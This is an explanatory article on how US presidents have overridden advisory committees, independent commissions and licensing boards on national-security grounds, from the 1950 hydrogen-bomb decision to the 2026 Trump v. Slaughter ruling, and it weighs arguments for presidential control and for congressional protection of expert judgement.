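# Executive override of independent expert bodies on national-security grounds

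## What expert bodies can decide, and how a president can override them

In the United States, committees, commissions and boards of experts advise the government on dangerous technology, and some of them regulate it. Presidents have repeatedly set aside the judgement of these bodies, often citing national security, in cases from the hydrogen bomb in 1950 to the 2026 dispute over who should test the most capable AI models. What a president may lawfully do to an expert body depends largely on the powers Congress gave it at the start, which differ widely.

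In October 1949 the General Advisory Committee (GAC), the scientists who advised the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), declined to endorse a high-priority programme to develop the hydrogen bomb. In the committee's report, six of them recommended "strongly against" it. President Harry Truman ordered work on the bomb to continue in January 1950. He broke no law, because the law did not require the committee's consent. By contrast, a statute lists the grounds for removing a member of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which has licensed civilian reactors since 1975. The grounds are "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office", according to the text on FindLaw. President Donald Trump dismissed Commissioner Christopher Hanson in June 2025 in an email that mentioned none of them, according to Michigan Public's *President Trump fires a member of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission*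 (2025).

### Three kinds of body

An advisory body may make recommendations, but officials do not need its consent to act. Congress created the General Advisory Committee (GAC) of the Atomic Energy Commission on these terms in the *Atomic Energy Act of 1946*. The president appointed its nine members from civilian life "to advise the Commission on scientific and technical matters". They chose their own chairman and had to meet at least four times a year, but they could not block a test, a budget or a bomb. In 1972 Congress applied the same limit to most committees of outside advisers to the executive through the Federal Advisory Committee Act. Under that Act, now part of the U.S. Code (2024), the function of such committees "should be advisory only". Under another provision of the Code, the president or another federal officer "solely" decides what to do about the matters they report on,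 unless a statute or the president provides otherwise.

Advice can still change a decision. In Michigan Public's *The U.S. relied on these science advisers* (2026), Juan Meza, a mathematician at the University of California, Merced, recalled serving on a committee that advised the Department of Energy against an investment in supercomputers. The department's leaders reluctantly followed the advice. The astrophysicist Kelly Holley-Bockelmann said in the same piece that when officials did not listen, members of a NASA committee still thought it important to "get it down on record". When a committee that advises the president submits a public report, Congress requires the president or a delegate to tell it within a year what action will follow, or why none will. This requirement does not apply to reports that stay classified.

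An independent commission, by contrast, has legal power to decide. Dissenting from an early order in *Trump v. Slaughter*, a case about the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), Justice Elena Kagan described such a commission in the usual way, as a bipartisan body of several members who serve staggered terms and whom the president cannot remove "except for good reason". It can typically write rules, decide individual cases and take violators to court. Its orders bind companies and private people within the field that Congress assigned to it, but outside that field it has no more power to stop an action than an advisory committee has.

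A binding board is one whose consent is legally required for a specified action. An independent commission can be a binding board for some purposes and not for others, because the term describes a power rather than a type of membership. The NRC is a binding board for civilian reactors. Under the U.S. Code, nobody in the United States may build, possess or use a reactor "except under and in accordance with a license" from the commission, but the same provision makes an exception for the section of the law that authorises military work.

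That exception dates from the 1946 Act, in which Congress required an AEC licence for most uses of atomic energy but exempted the weapons programme. The AEC could develop and make bombs only with the president's "express consent and direction", which it had to obtain at least once a year. A nuclear regulator can therefore stop a power company from building a reactor, but neither statute gives it comparable power to stop a president who wants a weapon.

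### Where independence comes from

Datla and Revesz (2013), in *Deconstructing Independent Agencies (and Executive Agencies)*, argued that federal agencies lie along a spectrum rather than in the two categories lawyers used to assign them, independent and executive. They surveyed agencies for features including removal protection, the number of members at the top, rules on partisan balance, and authority over budgets and communication with Congress. They concluded that a president may take any action toward an agency that falls within the president's constitutional powers, unless Congress has validly forbidden it by statute. If they are right, a board's protection depends on the specific prohibitions Congress has enacted, not on whether the board is labeled "independent."

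Removal protection has caused more litigation than any other prohibition. This statutory rule lets the president dismiss an official only for stated causes, not over policy differences. Congress specified the same three causes for the FTC in 1914, the AEC in 1946 and the NRC in 1974.

Fixed terms work alongside removal protection. A term alone only sets the date on which a job ends. The GAC's scientists had six-year terms, but Congress gave them no removal protection. The Congressional Research Service (2026), which works for Congress, judges that the two together have inhibited removals more clearly and have given officials considerable independence from the president. Removal protection may also cover a commissioner's seat but not the chairmanship. Under the U.S. Code, the NRC's chairman holds that post "during the pleasure of the President", so Trump could choose a new chairman in January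 2025 while Hanson, the previous one, stayed on as a commissioner with a term running to 2029.

It is unclear how much effect removal protection ever had. Bloomberg Law's *Legal Debate on Agency Independence Matters, Now More Than Ever* (2025) argues that it has historically had little effect on how officials behave, and the Congressional Research Service acknowledges that an appointee may follow the president's preferences regardless of the statute. Hanson was the first NRC commissioner dismissed by any president, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump fires Democratic member of Nuclear Regulatory Commission*. The NRC's fifty years without a dismissal could mean that its removal clause deterred presidents, or only that none of them wanted to dismiss a commissioner badly enough to test it. The clause is weaker now in any case, because the Supreme Court held in *Trump v. Slaughter*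 (June 2026) that the FTC's removal protection is unconstitutional. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) describes similar clauses elsewhere as "on precarious legal footing".

A body established by its own statute has a different kind of security, which protects the institution but not its members. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, ending an advisory committee that a statute requires is "beyond the legal discretion of an agency head." The provision for the GAC remained in law until Congress repealed it in 1977, according to the U.S. Code. A committee that an agency sets up at its own discretion lacks this protection.

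A body can have its own statute without its members being protected from removal. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB), which reviews counterterrorism programmes for their effect on privacy and civil liberties, is one example. Lawyers have traditionally counted it as independent, but *Testing the Independence Hypothesis* (2025) notes that its members have no removal protection. In January 2025 Trump asked three of them to resign and threatened to dismiss them if they refused.

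Access to information matters as much as any of these, because a board can't judge what it can't see, though it appears less often in lists of what makes an agency independent. Buckley, Conant and colleagues (1952), who were themselves members of the GAC, observed in *A report by the AEC General Advisory Committee* that Congress had not specified in the committee's founding law how it was to get the information on which to base its advice. In practice, the committee relied on the people it advised for that information.

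Classification makes that dependence stricter. Classified information is restricted by law to people with a clearance, or official permission to see it, which the executive grants and can withdraw. Congress went further in the 1946 Act and treated all data on making or using atomic weapons as restricted from the outset, unless the AEC found that publishing it would not harm security. Before a contractor's employee could see such data, the Federal Bureau of Investigation had to report on the person's "character, associations, and loyalty", and the AEC had to decide that access would not endanger security. An expert may therefore have a protected seat, a long term and a statutory right to be heard, but still be unable to read the document central to a dispute.

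### Four forms of override

An override is any act by which the executive defeats an expert body's judgement. It can take four forms:

- Rejecting the advice. Truman did this to the GAC in 1950, and the committee went on meeting.
- Replacing the members or abolishing the body. By the end of September 2025 the Trump administration had cut some 160 expert advisory committees, about 15 per cent of the total, according to Bloomberg Law's *Trump Axes Expert Panels at Historic Clip* (2025).
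- Moving the decision elsewhere, also known as a bypass. The body keeps its powers on paper while another office decides, or while officials act under another law. In May 2025 Trump signed orders that gave the Energy Secretary authority to approve some advanced reactor designs and projects, as reported in the Los Angeles Times' *Trump fires Democratic commissioner of independent agency that oversees nuclear safety* (2025).
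- Withholding information. In 1954 the AEC stripped J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had chaired the GAC, of his clearance.

The kind of body largely determines which of these a president needs. A president can simply reject an advisory committee's advice, and would do more only to avoid hearing it again or to keep it off the record. An independent commission's decision has legal force, so the president cannot simply reject it and has to change who makes it, by dismissing members or by finding another office with a plausible claim to the same power. A binding board is harder still to get around. If the president cannot lawfully act without its consent, the president must find an exception in the statute, install members who will consent, or persuade Congress to change the law.

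The four methods also differ in how visible they are to outsiders. A dismissal makes the news the same week. A bypass can look like routine reorganisation, since the commission still exists and issues licences. Withholding information may leave no trace, because a board has no reason to complain about a document it doesn't know exists.

### Why a security claim differs from other reasons

Most of the reasons that presidents and their staff give for an override are open to argument. The White House described the advisory committees that it dissolved as "redundant, unnecessary, or ineffective". Anyone can check that description against the public record. Bloomberg Law did, and found that the administration had ended almost a third of the 160 committees against the recommendations of the agencies that oversaw them. A White House spokesperson defended Hanson's dismissal by saying that organisations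 are more effective when their leaders are "rowing in the same direction". Critics could answer that Congress designed the NRC so that it would not have to follow the president's direction, and several members of Congress said something similar.

A security claim is an assertion by the executive that national security requires a decision, whether or not the executive discloses its evidence. Often the evidence stays classified. The people best placed to dispute the claim may lack the clearance to read it, or may have read it and be unable to respond publicly without committing a crime. Congress has written some of this secrecy into the law on advisers. The Federal Advisory Committee Act does not apply to committees that the Central Intelligence Agency sets up or uses. The Director of National Intelligence can also exempt the office's own committees by determining that they cannot comply with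 the Act "for reasons of national security."

The president's constitutional position adds weight to the claim. Truman's *Statement by the President on the Hydrogen Bomb* (1950) began with his responsibility "as Commander in Chief of the Armed Forces". Physicists could not rebut that argument on technical grounds, because it rested on his office. A reactor licence depends mostly on matters that engineers can settle or at least narrow, such as whether a cooling system will hold. A decision to build a weapon also depends on what an adversary will do and how much risk the country should bear, and an elected commander in chief has a claim to decide those questions that a technical adviser lacks. Congress accepted this in 1946, when it let military representatives who thought the AEC was neglecting the needs of the armed services take the dispute to the Secretaries of War and the Navy, and from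 there to the president, "whose decision shall be final".

Courts tend to defer to the executive on security matters, accepting its judgement without deciding the matter afresh. Judges have said that they lack the expertise and information to weigh such judgements, and in *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988) the Supreme Court held that a federal appeals board for civil servants could not review the merits of a decision to deny a security clearance. Judges are more willing to decide whether a statute gives the president a power at all, which is a legal question, than whether the president used that power wisely.

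### The main bodies

The table covers the GAC, the four other bodies above, and the Commerce Department's centre for testing frontier AI models (CAISI, called the AI Safety Institute until 2025).

| Body | Founded | Legal power | Form of override |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAC | 1946 | Advice to the AEC | Rejected advice, 1950 |
| AEC | 1946 | Licences for civilian uses; weapons work only with the president's consent | None needed on weapons, where the Act gave the president the decision |
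| NRC | 1975 | Binding licences for civilian reactors | Dismissal of a member and bypass through the Energy Secretary, 2025 |
| FTC | 1914 | Rules, adjudication and lawsuits against companies | Dismissal of two members, 2025 |
| PCLOB | 2004 | Review of counterterrorism programmes, and advice | Removal of members, 2025 |
| CAISI | 2023 | Tests of frontier AI models, at first by voluntary agreement | Bypass through security agencies, 2026 |

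## The view that security decisions belong to the elected president

When Truman settled the hydrogen bomb question as commander in chief, he relied on the view, long held in American law, that the president should have the last word on national security. Its supporters argue that the president answers to voters, sees more of the problem than any specialist, and can act fast and in secret. Since June 2026 they can also cite a Supreme Court majority that has adopted the constitutional argument that all executive power is the president's. Most of them were writing about courts, Congress or trade regulators, and not all of their arguments apply equally well to a board of scientists.

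### Accountability

Alexander Hamilton made the classic case in 1788 in *The Federalist*, a series of essays urging ratification of the Constitution. Putting several people in charge of the executive, he wrote, "tends to conceal faults and destroy responsibility", because they accuse one another and the public cannot tell who is to blame. Chief Justice John Roberts built on this passage in his opinion for the Supreme Court in *Trump v. Slaughter*, arguing that if a president uses power badly, people know "whom to blame—and whom to fire". Members of the NRC are not elected. Caruso (2026), in *Supreme Court rules for presidential removal power in Trump v. Slaughter*, complained that insulated commissioners could make policy, bring enforcement cases and decide disputes that affected millions of Americans, "with no meaningful check on their power".

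A board can also let a president avoid responsibility. Charles Pinckney warned the Constitutional Convention that an able council would thwart a president, while a president with a weak one would "shelter himself under their sanction". By that reasoning, a president who needed a board's consent to build a weapon could blame the board whether or not the weapon was built.

This view assumes that voters can see what the president decided. Hamilton made the same assumption when he argued that a divided executive would deprive the people of two safeguards, one of which was the chance to discover misconduct "with facility and clearness". Classification takes away much of that chance. Posner (2013) answers this objection in *Deference to the Executive in the United States After September 11*, arguing that the executive can hide what goes into counterterrorism policy but not the "output", because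 everyone can see whether terrorists have killed civilians.

Elections hold a president accountable for security decisions when failure comes soon and voters can trace its cause. They work much less well for the decisions on which presidents have overruled scientists. The main harm from a new weapon may be an arms race that peaks under a later president. An unsafe reactor can run for decades without an accident, so voters can learn almost nothing from an accident-free first term about whether a president was right to ignore the engineers. Even when a failure is visible, voters weigh it alongside taxes and wages, and a second-term president is not on the ballot.

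Justice Sonia Sotomayor, dissenting in *Slaughter*, also disputed that commissioners had ever been outside the president's control. Presidents often pick the chair, they influence the budget, and under the old rules they could dismiss a commissioner for neglect. She pointed out that the FTC's priorities changed from Bush to Obama to Trump to Biden while the limits on removal were in force. This is a good reply to the charge that nobody could check the commissioners, but it also suggests that they were less independent than their defenders thought.

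### Breadth

An expert body usually understands only one part of a decision. The GAC advised on science, but the choice to build a hydrogen bomb also involved allies and war plans, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff disputed the committee's military views. Supporters of presidential authority argue that only the president receives advice on all of these at once.

The best-known judicial statement of this point is in the Supreme Court's *United States v. Curtiss-Wright Export Corp* (1936). Prosecutors had charged the company with conspiring to sell fifteen machine guns to Bolivia, which was then fighting Paraguay over the Chaco region. Congress had authorised the president to ban such sales if he found that a ban might help to restore peace, and Franklin Roosevelt imposed one the same day. The company argued that Congress had unlawfully handed over its power to make law. Justice George Sutherland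 rejected this argument. He wrote that Congress must often allow the president more freedom in foreign affairs than it could at home, because the president has "the better opportunity of knowing the conditions which prevail in foreign countries". Diplomats and other agents report to the president, sometimes in confidence.

Posner made the same point more generally, arguing that a policy may seem sensible based on public information but be pointless or harmful given a secret fact or another policy that is itself secret. For example, a committee that advises against a weapon may not know what an intelligence source reported the week before.

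A president who overrules a board can always use this defence by saying that the missing fact is classified, and outsiders cannot check whether the secret is real. If officials withhold intelligence from a board and then dismiss its advice as uninformed, they are responsible for what it didn't know. Diplomatic reasons can justify accepting a reactor's risk, but they cannot reduce it, and a president needs the engineers' honest estimate of the risk to judge whether it is worth taking.

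Sutherland also stressed that the arms ban dealt with a situation "entirely external to the United States", and he left open whether Congress could have given the president as much discretion over a domestic matter. Licensing a power reactor in Ohio is a domestic matter even if it has foreign consequences, so his reasoning may not extend to it.

### Speed and secrecy

Sutherland's opinion is also a main source for the claim that one person must make security decisions. He quoted an 1816 Senate committee's statement that success in dealing with foreign nations often depends on "secrecy and dispatch", and he recalled that George Washington had refused to show the House of Representatives the papers on the Jay Treaty with Britain. He also wrote that the president is the "sole organ of the federal government in the field of international relations" and needs no act of Congress to exercise that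 power.

Sutherland did not need that last claim to decide the case, because Congress had authorised the arms ban. He also added that the power remained subject to the Constitution. According to Cotter, in *United States v. Curtiss-Wright Export Corp. (1936)*, the executive branch has often relied on the opinion since, but the Court has not fully adopted its breadth. Sutherland had also written *Humphrey's Executor v. United States*, the 1935 decision that upheld removal protection at the FTC, so he evidently saw no conflict between broad presidential power in foreign affairs and the independence of a domestic commission.

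Posner and Adrian Vermeule, another law professor, turned the point about speed and secrecy into a general theory after the attacks of 11 September 2001. In *Accommodating Emergencies*, Posner and Vermeule (2003) criticised the "strict" view, which holds that constitutional rules stay the same in an emergency, while the rival "accommodation" view holds that they should relax. Their later "deference thesis" holds that legislatures, courts and other institutions should defer to the executive's policy decisions during security emergencies. They argue that the executive is a hierarchy, commands trained forces and can keep secrets, whereas Congress and the courts are open bodies that would lose much of their value if they met behind closed doors. The Volokh Conspiracy, a legal blog, summarised a further claim that even when the executive gets something wrong, judges and legislators who try to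 correct it are, on average, unlikely to improve matters.

Posner presented the thesis as a presumption that the executive gets the benefit of the doubt, at least in the short term, while critics remain free to offer advice. He thought the presumption also applied inside the executive branch, where officials should follow the president's orders.

The political theorist Stephen Holmes replied with an example from a hospital. When his daughter needed an emergency transfusion, two nurses read her blood type aloud, one from the bag and the other from her chart, then swapped and read it again. This took time, but hospitals require such procedures because people under pressure make elementary mistakes. Holmes argued that governments make them too, so an executive bound by rules will do better in a crisis than one that improvises, and Congress can help write the rules beforehand. A requirement to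 consult an expert board would be such a rule.

Posner answered that scripts suit emergencies that recur. In September 2001 the government did not know how many more attackers were in the country or what they planned, and it had to write new rules quickly and largely in secret. Unlike patients, who have no reason to outwit nurses, terrorists also gain a great deal from learning how the government hunts them. But he conceded in a footnote that a second al Qaeda attack would justify less deference than the first, because officials had learned so much about the group since.

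That concession narrows the thesis considerably. If deference should shrink as a threat becomes familiar, it should be weakest on the slow, well-studied questions that usually go to expert bodies. Truman gave his order three months after the GAC's advice on the hydrogen bomb, and no emergency required Trump to dismiss Hanson by email.

Secrecy is the stronger half of the argument, but Posner and Vermeule made it about Congress and the courts. A small board whose members hold clearances can meet in secret, as the GAC did. Expert boards also differ from courts in competence, since judges know little about security but a physicist knows more than the president about whether a bomb design will work.

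Posner had another reason for doubting that insiders can restrain a president. In 2011 the head of the Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive on what the law allows, told President Barack Obama that continuing military action in Libya would violate the War Powers Act. Obama preferred the contrary advice of other officials. Posner concluded that an office trying to block the president risks being ignored and pushed aside. The example is strong evidence about advisory bodies but weaker evidence about a binding board, because no law required the office's consent.

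It is also unclear who decides when an emergency has begun or ended. A writer in The American Conservative objected that presidents regularly contrive emergencies and inflate dangers to gain power. If so, a rule of deference rewards them for it, and the theory offers little protection against this. *The Scope of Deference* (2007), an Opinio Juris post defending the theory, admits to having nothing "illuminating to say about how boundaries should be determined in practice". It predicts that the reactions of the public and of elites will set the limits over time, which leaves the problem to voters who may not have seen the decision.

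### The constitutional argument

The *Slaughter* majority did not rest its case on emergencies, or on security at all. Its reasoning runs as follows:

1. The Vesting Clause of Article II gives "the executive Power" to one president. The framers chose this over the model of most states at the time, in which a governor could act only with a council's consent.
2. One person cannot run a government alone, so Congress creates offices to help. The people who hold them exercise the president's power and have none of their own.
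3. The president must "take Care that the Laws be faithfully executed", and can answer for other officials only by controlling them.
4. Control requires the power to dismiss. An official whom the president cannot dismiss could use the president's own power against the president's wishes.
5. The First Congress understood the Constitution this way in 1789, and early presidents agreed.
6. An agency that issues binding rules, decides cases and sues on behalf of the United States is executing the law. The president may therefore dismiss its leaders at will.

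The argument relies heavily on what Congress did in 1789, because the Constitution mentions removal only by impeachment. The House was creating a Department of Foreign Affairs, and the draft bill described its head as "removable by the President". Some members thought the Senate had to consent to a removal, and others thought Congress could choose who held the power. James Madison's group held that removal was part of the executive power, which the legislature had "no right to diminish or modify". The House struck out the clause because it might suggest that Congress was granting the power. The new wording treated the power as already the president's and specified only who would keep the department's papers when the president removed its head. Congress then did the same for the departments of War and the Treasury.

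Sotomayor read these events differently. She wrote that the House was debating whether the president could dismiss an officer without the Senate, and that no version of the bill said Congress could not limit the grounds for dismissal. She quoted Saikrishna Prakash, a scholar whose work the majority also relied on, as finding that the decision of 1789 did not settle whether Congress could set such limits. She added that Parliament had often restricted the English Crown's power to dismiss officers. Roberts replied that the two questions were "one and the same", because if the Constitution itself gives the president the power to remove officers, Congress can no more limit that power than it can limit the power to pardon.

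Roberts's reply is the weakest part of the argument. A president can hold a power without a grant from Congress and still be subject to limits set by Congress. The votes of 1789 are good evidence that no grant is needed. The evidence that Congress may impose no limits is mainly what Madison and his allies said in debate, along with later commentary that the two sides read in opposite ways. The majority also left room for an exception, and on the same day, the Congressional Research Service notes, the Court upheld removal protection for the governors of the Federal Reserve because of its "distinct historical tradition". It is hard to see why a tradition should matter if all executive power belongs to the president.

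Applied to expert bodies, this argument is broader than the others because the president can use it without making any security claim. But it is also limited to who holds an office, and does not by itself let a president skip a licence that a statute requires. Roberts wrote that the president is "not all powerful". Trump nevertheless welcomed the ruling as "greatly increasing Presidential Power at a time when it is most needed", according to Democracy Docket's *Shattering decades of precedent, Supreme Court expands Trump’s dismissal powers*.

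Justice Neil Gorsuch, who joined the majority, worried about this increase in the president's power. Congress has given the commissions power to make rules and judge disputes, perhaps because it believed they would stay independent. The president now controls those powers too. Gorsuch wrote that electoral accountability is "a good thing", but "it cannot be the only thing".

### Are the experts any better?

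Holders of this view also deny that presidents are displacing neutral experts. Gorsuch traced the ideal of neutral expertise to Woodrow Wilson and the legal scholar James Landis, who wanted specialists to govern at a distance from politics. As a counterexample, he cited William Humphrey, the FTC commissioner in the 1935 case. Humphrey was a former congressman who had lost a Senate race, and his main qualifications seem to have been loyalty to the Republican Party and close ties to Northwest lumber companies, whose industry the FTC had investigated. Gorsuch added that even real technical experts must trade off values when they make policy. Roberts argued that a commission shielded from the president tends to become more obedient to Congress.

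Supporters of this view also complain that regulators are timid. An official who approves a reactor that later leaks will face an inquiry, but not one who blocks a safe reactor. Regulators therefore have a reason to refuse or delay approval even when the country would be better off taking the risk.

These criticisms of the ideal are fair, but they do not show that presidents do better. A president nominated Humphrey and the Senate confirmed him, so politics reached the FTC through elected officials. An industry that can capture a commission can also lobby a White House, and if the president can remove commissioners at will, the industry has to persuade only one person. Commissioners can also be timid towards the president, and some will soften an unwelcome finding if they could lose their jobs over it.

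### What would count against the view

Examples of bad decisions by presidents will not change the mind of someone who believes that an elected president has the right to be wrong. The claims about competence and accountability are easier to test. If presidents answer to voters for security decisions, some should have lost support when an override turned out badly. The view would be weaker if the important facts usually came out only after the president responsible had left office.

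Declassified files can test the argument from breadth by showing whether the president knew something decisive that the board did not. If both had the same intelligence, the president may still have had the authority to decide, but not because of knowing more. Dates can test the argument from speed by showing whether there was time to consult the board. The argument from secrecy can be tested by comparing leaks from cleared boards with leaks from the executive, which have included the Bush administration's secret legal memos on interrogation and surveillance.

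The constitutional argument depends on older evidence. It would be much weaker if Washington or Jefferson turned out to have accepted a statute that expressly barred a president from dismissing an executive officer without cause. Sotomayor's closest example is a commission that Congress set up in 1790 to settle the states' debts from the Revolutionary War. Its three members had fixed terms, and the statute did not mention removal. Sotomayor read the fixed terms as ruling out early dismissal, but Roberts concluded from the statute's silence that Washington could have dismissed the members at any time.

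## The view that Congress can and should bind the president to expert judgement

Congress creates almost every office through which a president governs. Many lawyers argue that Congress may also choose which official makes a particular decision and protect that official's judgement from the president. Those who want Congress to use this power over dangerous technology add that a president eager for a reactor or a weapon is badly placed to judge whether it is safe. The *Slaughter* ruling weakened removal protection, the best-known legal tool for this purpose, but much of the argument does not depend on that tool.

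### Overseeing a decision and making it

Strauss (2007) argued in *Overseer, or “The Decider”?* that when Congress authorises the Environmental Protection Agency to limit a pollutant, the president may supervise the agency but may not set the limit. Peter Strauss, a professor at Columbia Law School, had been the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's first general counsel in the 1970s. He held that a president may press an agency head for a particular result and, where the law allows, dismiss one who refuses. But an official to whom Congress has given a decision must only treat the president's view with respect, need not obey it, and is personally responsible for the result.

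Strauss drew this from Article II, under which the president may "require the Opinion, in writing" of department heads about their duties, and must take care that the laws "be faithfully executed". Both phrases suggest that other people will execute the laws. A statute that assigns a decision to a particular official is also one of the laws the president must see carried out. Strauss admitted that the text is ambiguous, since Article II also gives the executive power to the president. Attorneys general have long disagreed about it. William Wirt advised in 1823 that a president who performed another officer's statutory duty would be violating the law. Caleb Cushing advised in 1855 that no department head could lawfully act against the president's will, because otherwise Congress could divide up executive power until the president had none.

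Andrew Jackson wanted to take the government's deposits out of the Bank of the United States, but by statute only the Secretary of the Treasury could order that. Louis McLane declined, so Jackson replaced him with William Duane. Duane also declined, and in September 1833 Jackson dismissed him and installed Roger Taney, who gave the order almost at once. The Senate censured Jackson and refused to confirm Taney as Secretary. A century later, before the United States entered the Second World War, Franklin Roosevelt wanted to let Germany buy helium, but the government lawyer Robert Jackson advised him that the decision belonged to the Interior Secretary, Harold Ickes. Ickes refused, and Roosevelt chose to keep him and give up the sale.

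Strauss's rule will not stop a president who can dismiss officials and is willing to accept the consequences. But the president must then find someone willing to sign the decision, and that search is public. The rule also applies to officials who have no protection from removal. In 1993 a federal appeals court considered allegations that President George H. W. Bush had secretly told a committee how to vote on an exemption from the Endangered Species Act. Although Bush could have dismissed nearly all the members at will, the court held that presidents and their staff could not lobby the committee in private, because Congress had required it to decide on a formal record.

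Stack (2006), in *The President's Statutory Powers to Administer the Laws*, proposed a related rule for reading statutes, under which the president may direct a decision only if Congress granted the power to the president by name. Congress has often given officials a power and expressly made it subject to presidential control, so Stack inferred that when Congress left those words out, it did so deliberately. He also thought the rule would restrain presidents, who have strong incentives to find new powers in old statutes and whom Congress is poorly equipped to police.

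Stack's test produces a clear result in nuclear law, where Congress named the president in the provisions on making bombs but only the commission in those on licensing reactors. A president who claimed to issue a reactor licence personally would be claiming a power that Congress gave to the commission.

Before she joined the Supreme Court, Elena Kagan took the opposite view from Stack on statutory silence. In *Presidential Administration*, Kagan (2001) argued that courts should presume that the president may direct the officials to whom Congress delegates power, unless Congress has indicated otherwise. Their disagreement is narrower than it seems, because it is about what Congress means when a statute does not mention the president, and Congress can settle that by adding a sentence to the statute.

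A harder problem is that a president may never need to give an order. Barron (2008), in *From Takeover to Merger*, found Strauss's critique persuasive but focused on the politicisation of the agencies themselves. An agency head chosen for loyalty will usually reach the president's preferred answer without being told to, so the distinction between overseeing and deciding then offers very little protection.

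Strauss also confined his argument to ordinary domestic administration. He set aside the president's powers as commander in chief and acknowledged that the case for an inherent presidential power to decide is "stronger" in foreign relations and military affairs. His theory therefore gives little support to a board that wants to stop a bomb, though it does apply to a power company's reactor.

### Promoters and regulators

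Another argument for protecting expert judgement concerns conflict of interest, and the AEC is the standard example. According to the NRC, Congress told the AEC in the Atomic Energy Act of 1954 both to encourage wide participation in the peaceful use of atomic energy and to protect the public from its radiation. A strict safety rule could slow the industry that the same commissioners were supposed to build up. During the 1960s, critics increasingly charged that the AEC's rules on reactor safety, radiation and plant siting were too weak.

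The Senate Committee on Government Operations reported in *Energy Reorganization Act of 1974* (1974) that the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) gave much more money and attention to developing civilian reactors than to regulating them. In the 1969 budget, regulation received $9 million of the $239 million for both jobs, or 3.8 per cent. Its share had risen to 14 per cent by 1974, but the number of plants running, under construction or planned had grown from 104 to 247. The regulatory division had 1,400 of the AEC's 7,439 staff. Development took so much of the commissioners' attention that they left daily regulation to a director. An internal AEC study had also found the safeguards against theft of bomb-grade material from private companies "entirely inadequate".

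According to the NRC's *Our History*, both supporters and critics of nuclear power came to favour a split. President Gerald Ford signed the Energy Reorganization Act on 11 October 1974. The NRC and a separate Energy Research and Development Administration (ERDA) opened on 19 January 1975, and ERDA became part of the new Department of Energy in 1977 (Wellock and Boyle, *Atomic Fission*, 2025). Under the administration's original bill, the regulator would have had to rely on ERDA's staff or outside contractors for safety research. The Senate committee gave the regulator its own researchers and guaranteed it access to ERDA's information, so that it would not have to rely on the developers' judgement of what was safe.

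The AEC's history is good evidence that one body should not both promote and regulate nuclear power, but it supports removal protection less well. The AEC's commissioners already had the same protection as the FTC's, which shielded them from the president but did nothing about the conflict inside their own agency. Splitting the agency does not address a conflict in the White House. If the president is the chief promoter of nuclear power and can direct both agencies, one person again controls both functions, which is close to what former NRC chairs have complained of since 2025.

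Separation did not guarantee good regulation either. On its blog, the NRC (2014) credited the split with "ensuring credible oversight of the nuclear industry". Yet in March 1979, four years after the NRC opened, about half the core of a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania melted. Although the NRC had not been promoting reactors, it had given too little weight to operator training and to small equipment failures that could grow into severe accidents, and it put much more emphasis on both afterwards.

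### The dissent in *Slaughter*

Justice Sotomayor's dissent is now the fullest defence of Congress's power to protect expert decisions. It opens with a list of functions that Congress and presidents have agreed to keep at a distance from partisan politics, starting with "the management of nuclear energy".

Sotomayor first argued from long practice. In 1887 Congress created the Interstate Commerce Commission to regulate the railways and gave its members the removal protection that it later copied for the FTC. It gave similar protection to a customs board in 1890, the Federal Reserve Board in 1913, and dozens of bodies after that. More than a dozen presidents worked with this arrangement and none vetoed such a bill. The government's lawyers could point to only one signing statement that questioned the protections. Roberts replied that a practice's age does not make it lawful, since in 1983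 the Supreme Court had struck down a fifty-year-old device that let one house of Congress cancel executive actions. Sotomayor answered that the device broke explicit constitutional rules for making law, whereas no clause forbids limits on removal.

The most persuasive part of this record is the practice before 1935, when the Court upheld FTC commissioners' protection from removal. Presidents who signed similar bills after that may only have been accepting the ruling, but those who signed the early bills had no such ruling to follow.

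Sotomayor's textual argument starts from the fact that the Constitution does not mention removal except by impeachment. The Constitutional Convention did not discuss it either. Hamilton, who wanted a single strong executive, told voters during ratification that the Senate's consent would be needed "to displace as well as to appoint" officers. Roberts linked the power to remove with the power to appoint, but Sotomayor pointed out that the president's power to appoint is limited, because the Senate must agree and Congress must first create the office.

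Silence does not prove that Congress may impose whatever limits it likes, and the legal scholar Jerry Mashaw offers a more modest reading. He infers from the grant of executive power and the duty of faithful execution that the president may normally make sure lower officials follow the law, but only as a default "in the absence of contrary statutory language". This reading explains why presidents could dismiss officers in 1789 without asking Congress, and it leaves Congress free to change the rule.

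Sotomayor challenged the exception for the Federal Reserve most forcefully. In *Trump v. Cook*, the Court traced the Fed's special tradition to the first Banks of the United States, which the founders had kept independent because they feared political meddling with money. She agreed, but asked why the reasoning should apply only to monetary policy. The Fed can also seek penalties of up to $1 million a day, which looks much like the law enforcement that led to the FTC losing its protection. A test based on historical predecessors is especially hard for regulators of newer technologies to meet. Nuclear regulators have no predecessor from 1791, though political pressure on a reactor inspector could also end in calamity.

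Roberts asked, fairly, what would stop Congress from taking the Environmental Protection Agency or most of the Justice Department out of the president's control if it may protect any office that it reasonably thinks should be independent. Sotomayor replied that this had not happened in nearly a century, and that the courts could step in if Congress kept a president from performing constitutional duties "in areas like war or foreign affairs". That is a large concession, because even the dissenters would not necessarily let Congress give a board the final decision on a weapon.

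The dissent is also mainly about what Congress may do. Sotomayor wrote that neither she nor the majority "knows with certainty" whether presidential control would bring better government, so she would leave the choice to elected politicians.

### Secret programmes

In ordinary regulation, an expert body is only one check among several. Under the Senate committee's 1974 bill, citizens' groups that opposed a licence could ask for safety studies, workers in the industry had to report defects, and the new commission had to tell Congress and the public about abnormal events at licensed plants. If the regulator missed a problem, a newspaper or a lawsuit might still reveal it.

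Classified work has almost none of this, so the case for an independent check is stronger there. The committee partly recognised the point. It called an internal safety inspectorate "especially imperative" because the new commission would have no licensing power over ERDA's non-commercial nuclear work. The inspectorate would cover nuclear materials in the weapons programme, but its head would be an assistant administrator inside ERDA, which had also taken over the AEC's military work. ERDA would therefore judge the safety of its own weapons work, an arrangement like the one Congress had just ended for civilian reactors, even though outsiders could see less of the weapons work.

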